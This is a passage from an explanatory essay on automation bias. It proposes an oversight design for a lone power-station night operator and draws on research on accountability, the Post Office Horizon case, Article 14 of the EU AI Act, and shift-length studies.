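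Everyone in that experiment and in the dermatology experiment on cited sources answered first, so neither can show how much answering first helped. In Everett's randomised trial, an AI opinion improved doctors' diagnoses whether it came before or after their own. The case for recording one's own answer first therefore rests more on the arithmetic of disagreement than on a direct test.

Srinivasan and Thomason tested an AI that gave reasons why its answer might be wrong when a user's trust was high, and reasons in favour of its answer when trust was low. This cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. Forcing users to pause reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance. Users had to report their trust after every case, because the researchers could not infer it well enough from behaviour. They also learned the right answer each time, which the night operator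 seldom does.

Jovchevski and colleagues propose similar measures, including prompts to reflect and explicit reasons for doubting a recommendation. Their argument is philosophical, and they did not test it. For a lone operator, the most useful reason for doubt is one she can check outside the program, such as "the vibration sensor on pump 2 may be loose".

### Accountability without defensiveness

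People may check an automated system more if they expect to have to explain themselves. In 2000 Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported that students made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This agrees with Cymek's finding that partners stopped loafing when they expected individual feedback.

With professional pilots, however, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to check the automation and made fewer errors, but this came from a later analysis, and careful pilots may just feel more responsible. Perhaps the students had little reason to care until they were held accountable, while most pilots already had good reasons to.

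Accountability can also make decisions worse, because people sometimes anticipate what the person they answer to wants, as Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*. Managers who reprimand the night operator for needless stops but excuse errors made on the program's advice encourage the operator to follow the program to avoid blame, and more accountability of this kind would strengthen that tendency.

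In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages careful thought mainly when people don't know what their audience wants to hear, and when they must justify how they decided rather than how things turned out. On this view, the manager should ask whether the operator listened to the pump and recorded what she heard. If she did both and then stopped a pump that turned out to be healthy, she should face no penalty. The manager would also have to review some uneventful nights, or the operator would learn to expect questions only after something has gone wrong.

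### Colleagues elsewhere

To check the operator independently, a remote colleague needs a separate temperature reading rather than a copy of her screen, and he should give his opinion before hearing hers. Estimates of dependence between two people support this arrangement, but they are engineering conventions rather than tests of remote colleagues. The link costs money, and a colleague who watches many sites may be busy when she calls.

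Sharing reports with operators at other sites can help, because they may have seen the same fault. Suppose the program misjudges a certain bearing about once every ten months at each station. One operator would wait 20 months on average to see it twice, and might never connect the two events. If operators at 20 stations shared their reports, they would have two within about a month. A sub-postmaster who could compare reports this way would not have had to rely on a helpline to learn whether others had the same problem.

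The Aviation Safety Reporting System is one model for collecting operators' reports. NASA runs it on behalf of the regulator, so pilots do not report to the body that could discipline them. An open forum would be cheaper, but operators could conclude from a few vivid stories that a sound program is faulty. Each report should therefore include the readings, and someone should count how often the program was right in similar cases.

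Shorter shifts address fatigue, which a remote colleague or a forum cannot relieve. In 2005 Simon Folkard and colleagues pooled studies of industrial accidents and estimated that the risk was about 27% higher on twelve-hour shifts than on eight-hour ones. The workers in those studies were not necessarily alone or watching automated systems. Moving from two shifts a day to three also requires more staff and an extra handover, and the captain of NCL Salten forgot the watch alarm during a handover.

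### Investigating before blaming

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) presents the Post Office scandal as a notable case of automation bias. That description fits some people who accepted Horizon's figures, but it points to the wrong remedy for the sub-postmasters who already suspected the system. They needed access to the transaction data and a way to dispute a shortfall without paying it first.

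The night operator needs a readable log of the valve's position, every change of mode, and whether she or the controller made the change. If resetting an alarm had returned the valve to automatic, she could find this out in a minute instead of wondering what she had done. Nobody should be able to alter the log without leaving a trace, and managers should not use it to time her breaks, or she will see it as a threat.

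The organisation should also require someone to investigate an unexplained discrepancy before attributing it to anyone. As the earlier example showed, an operator who catches most of her own errors is unlikely to have caused the next discrepancy. Investigation takes time, so an organisation might write off trivial discrepancies as long as it still counts them, because twenty small ones at the same branch or on the same pump may have a common cause.

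No experiment tests either measure. The case for them comes from the harm that sub-postmasters suffered without them, and from ordinary fairness.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias.

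For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database, the article also bars an organisation from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The second person need not be in the same room, because the Act's preamble says that the two people may work for different organisations and that it could be enough for the system to log their separate verifications.

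People make less effort when only the team's result counts, so two officers who each record a decision before seeing the other's have more reason to look carefully than two who agree on one answer. But they are still comparing the same pair of images, so a poor photograph can mislead them both.

Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed it, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as machinery.

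The legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier have questioned whether the law should require awareness of automation bias instead of regulating the risk directly. They argue that the law's focus on the companies that supply AI neglects the conditions in which people use it. The experiments partly support them. The life-support students who had only a warning knew that the aid could fail, yet 80% of them overlooked the first fault it missed. Skitka's training that named the two kinds of error worked better, but only against commission errors.

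Reminders to drivers also have a doubtful record. Kahn and colleagues describe a driver who died in 2016 after ignoring several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel of his Tesla. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars to add more prominent alerts and other controls. Four months later US regulators opened an investigation that covered the new software.

However, awareness is only one item in Article 14, and a company could meet the others with a good display and an easy override. If the night operator's station were in the EU, the article might cover her diagnostic program, since the Act classifies as high-risk any AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity. It would probably not cover the oil controller, which follows a fixed rule and may not count as AI.

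### A design for the night shift

The first change at the power station would be to wire a second thermometer directly to a dial beside the operator's screen. Checking would then take a few seconds instead of ten minutes, so it would be worth doing even if she thought a fault very unlikely. Her screen would also show the valve's position, so she could see that the cooler was clogging months before the temperature rose.

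Before working alone, the operator would spend a day on a simulator in which the temperature sensor fails without an alarm and the program reports a noisy pump as healthy. She would repeat the exercise each year.

On each shift she would make four rounds of the two pumps, listening to each for two minutes and recording her opinion before the program displayed its rating. This would take 16 minutes in total. With the accuracies given earlier, she and the program would disagree roughly once a night. When they did, she would inspect the vibration sensor and call a remote engineer, who would be awake, cover several stations, and have readings from separate sensors. He would give his opinion before hearing hers.

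She would also choose a time at steady load to work the oil valve by hand for ten minutes, with the high-temperature alarm still on. Together with the rounds, this would take less than 4% of a twelve-hour shift.

About once a month, as a test, the temperature on her screen would drift four degrees away from the dial while the controller kept using the true reading. The screen would show that it was a test as soon as she reported the difference, or after an hour if she did not. Any real alarm would cancel the test. Her manager would see how many tests she had caught, but would use the results to plan training, not to discipline her.

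| Part of the design | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Simulated failures of both kinds | Small experiments with students, by Bahner and colleagues; the yearly repeat is a judgement |
| Valve position on the screen | Experiments on transparent displays, and accidents such as China Airlines Flight 006 |
| Second thermometer | Engineering logic and the rule for when to check |
| Judging the pumps before seeing the rating | Arithmetic, with loose support from the ten-minute interruption that Parasuraman and colleagues tested |
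| Ten minutes of manual control | Bainbridge's advice and aviation practice; the length is a judgement |
| Monthly planted fault | Judgement, with indirect support from the second missed fault in training |
| Remote engineer with separate readings | Estimates of dependence; no direct test |
| Review of how she decided, not the outcome | Research on accountability, mostly away from automation |
| Readable log, shared reports and investigation before blame | The Post Office case and judgement |

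The design keeps the twelve-hour shift because the station's owners would probably resist paying for a third operator each day. If the log showed that she caught fewer planted faults or skipped more rounds towards morning, eight-hour shifts would be the better thing to try first. If the owners would pay for only two of these changes, the best choices would be the second thermometer, which is cheap and works even when she is tired, and the simulator day, which has the best experimental support on the list.
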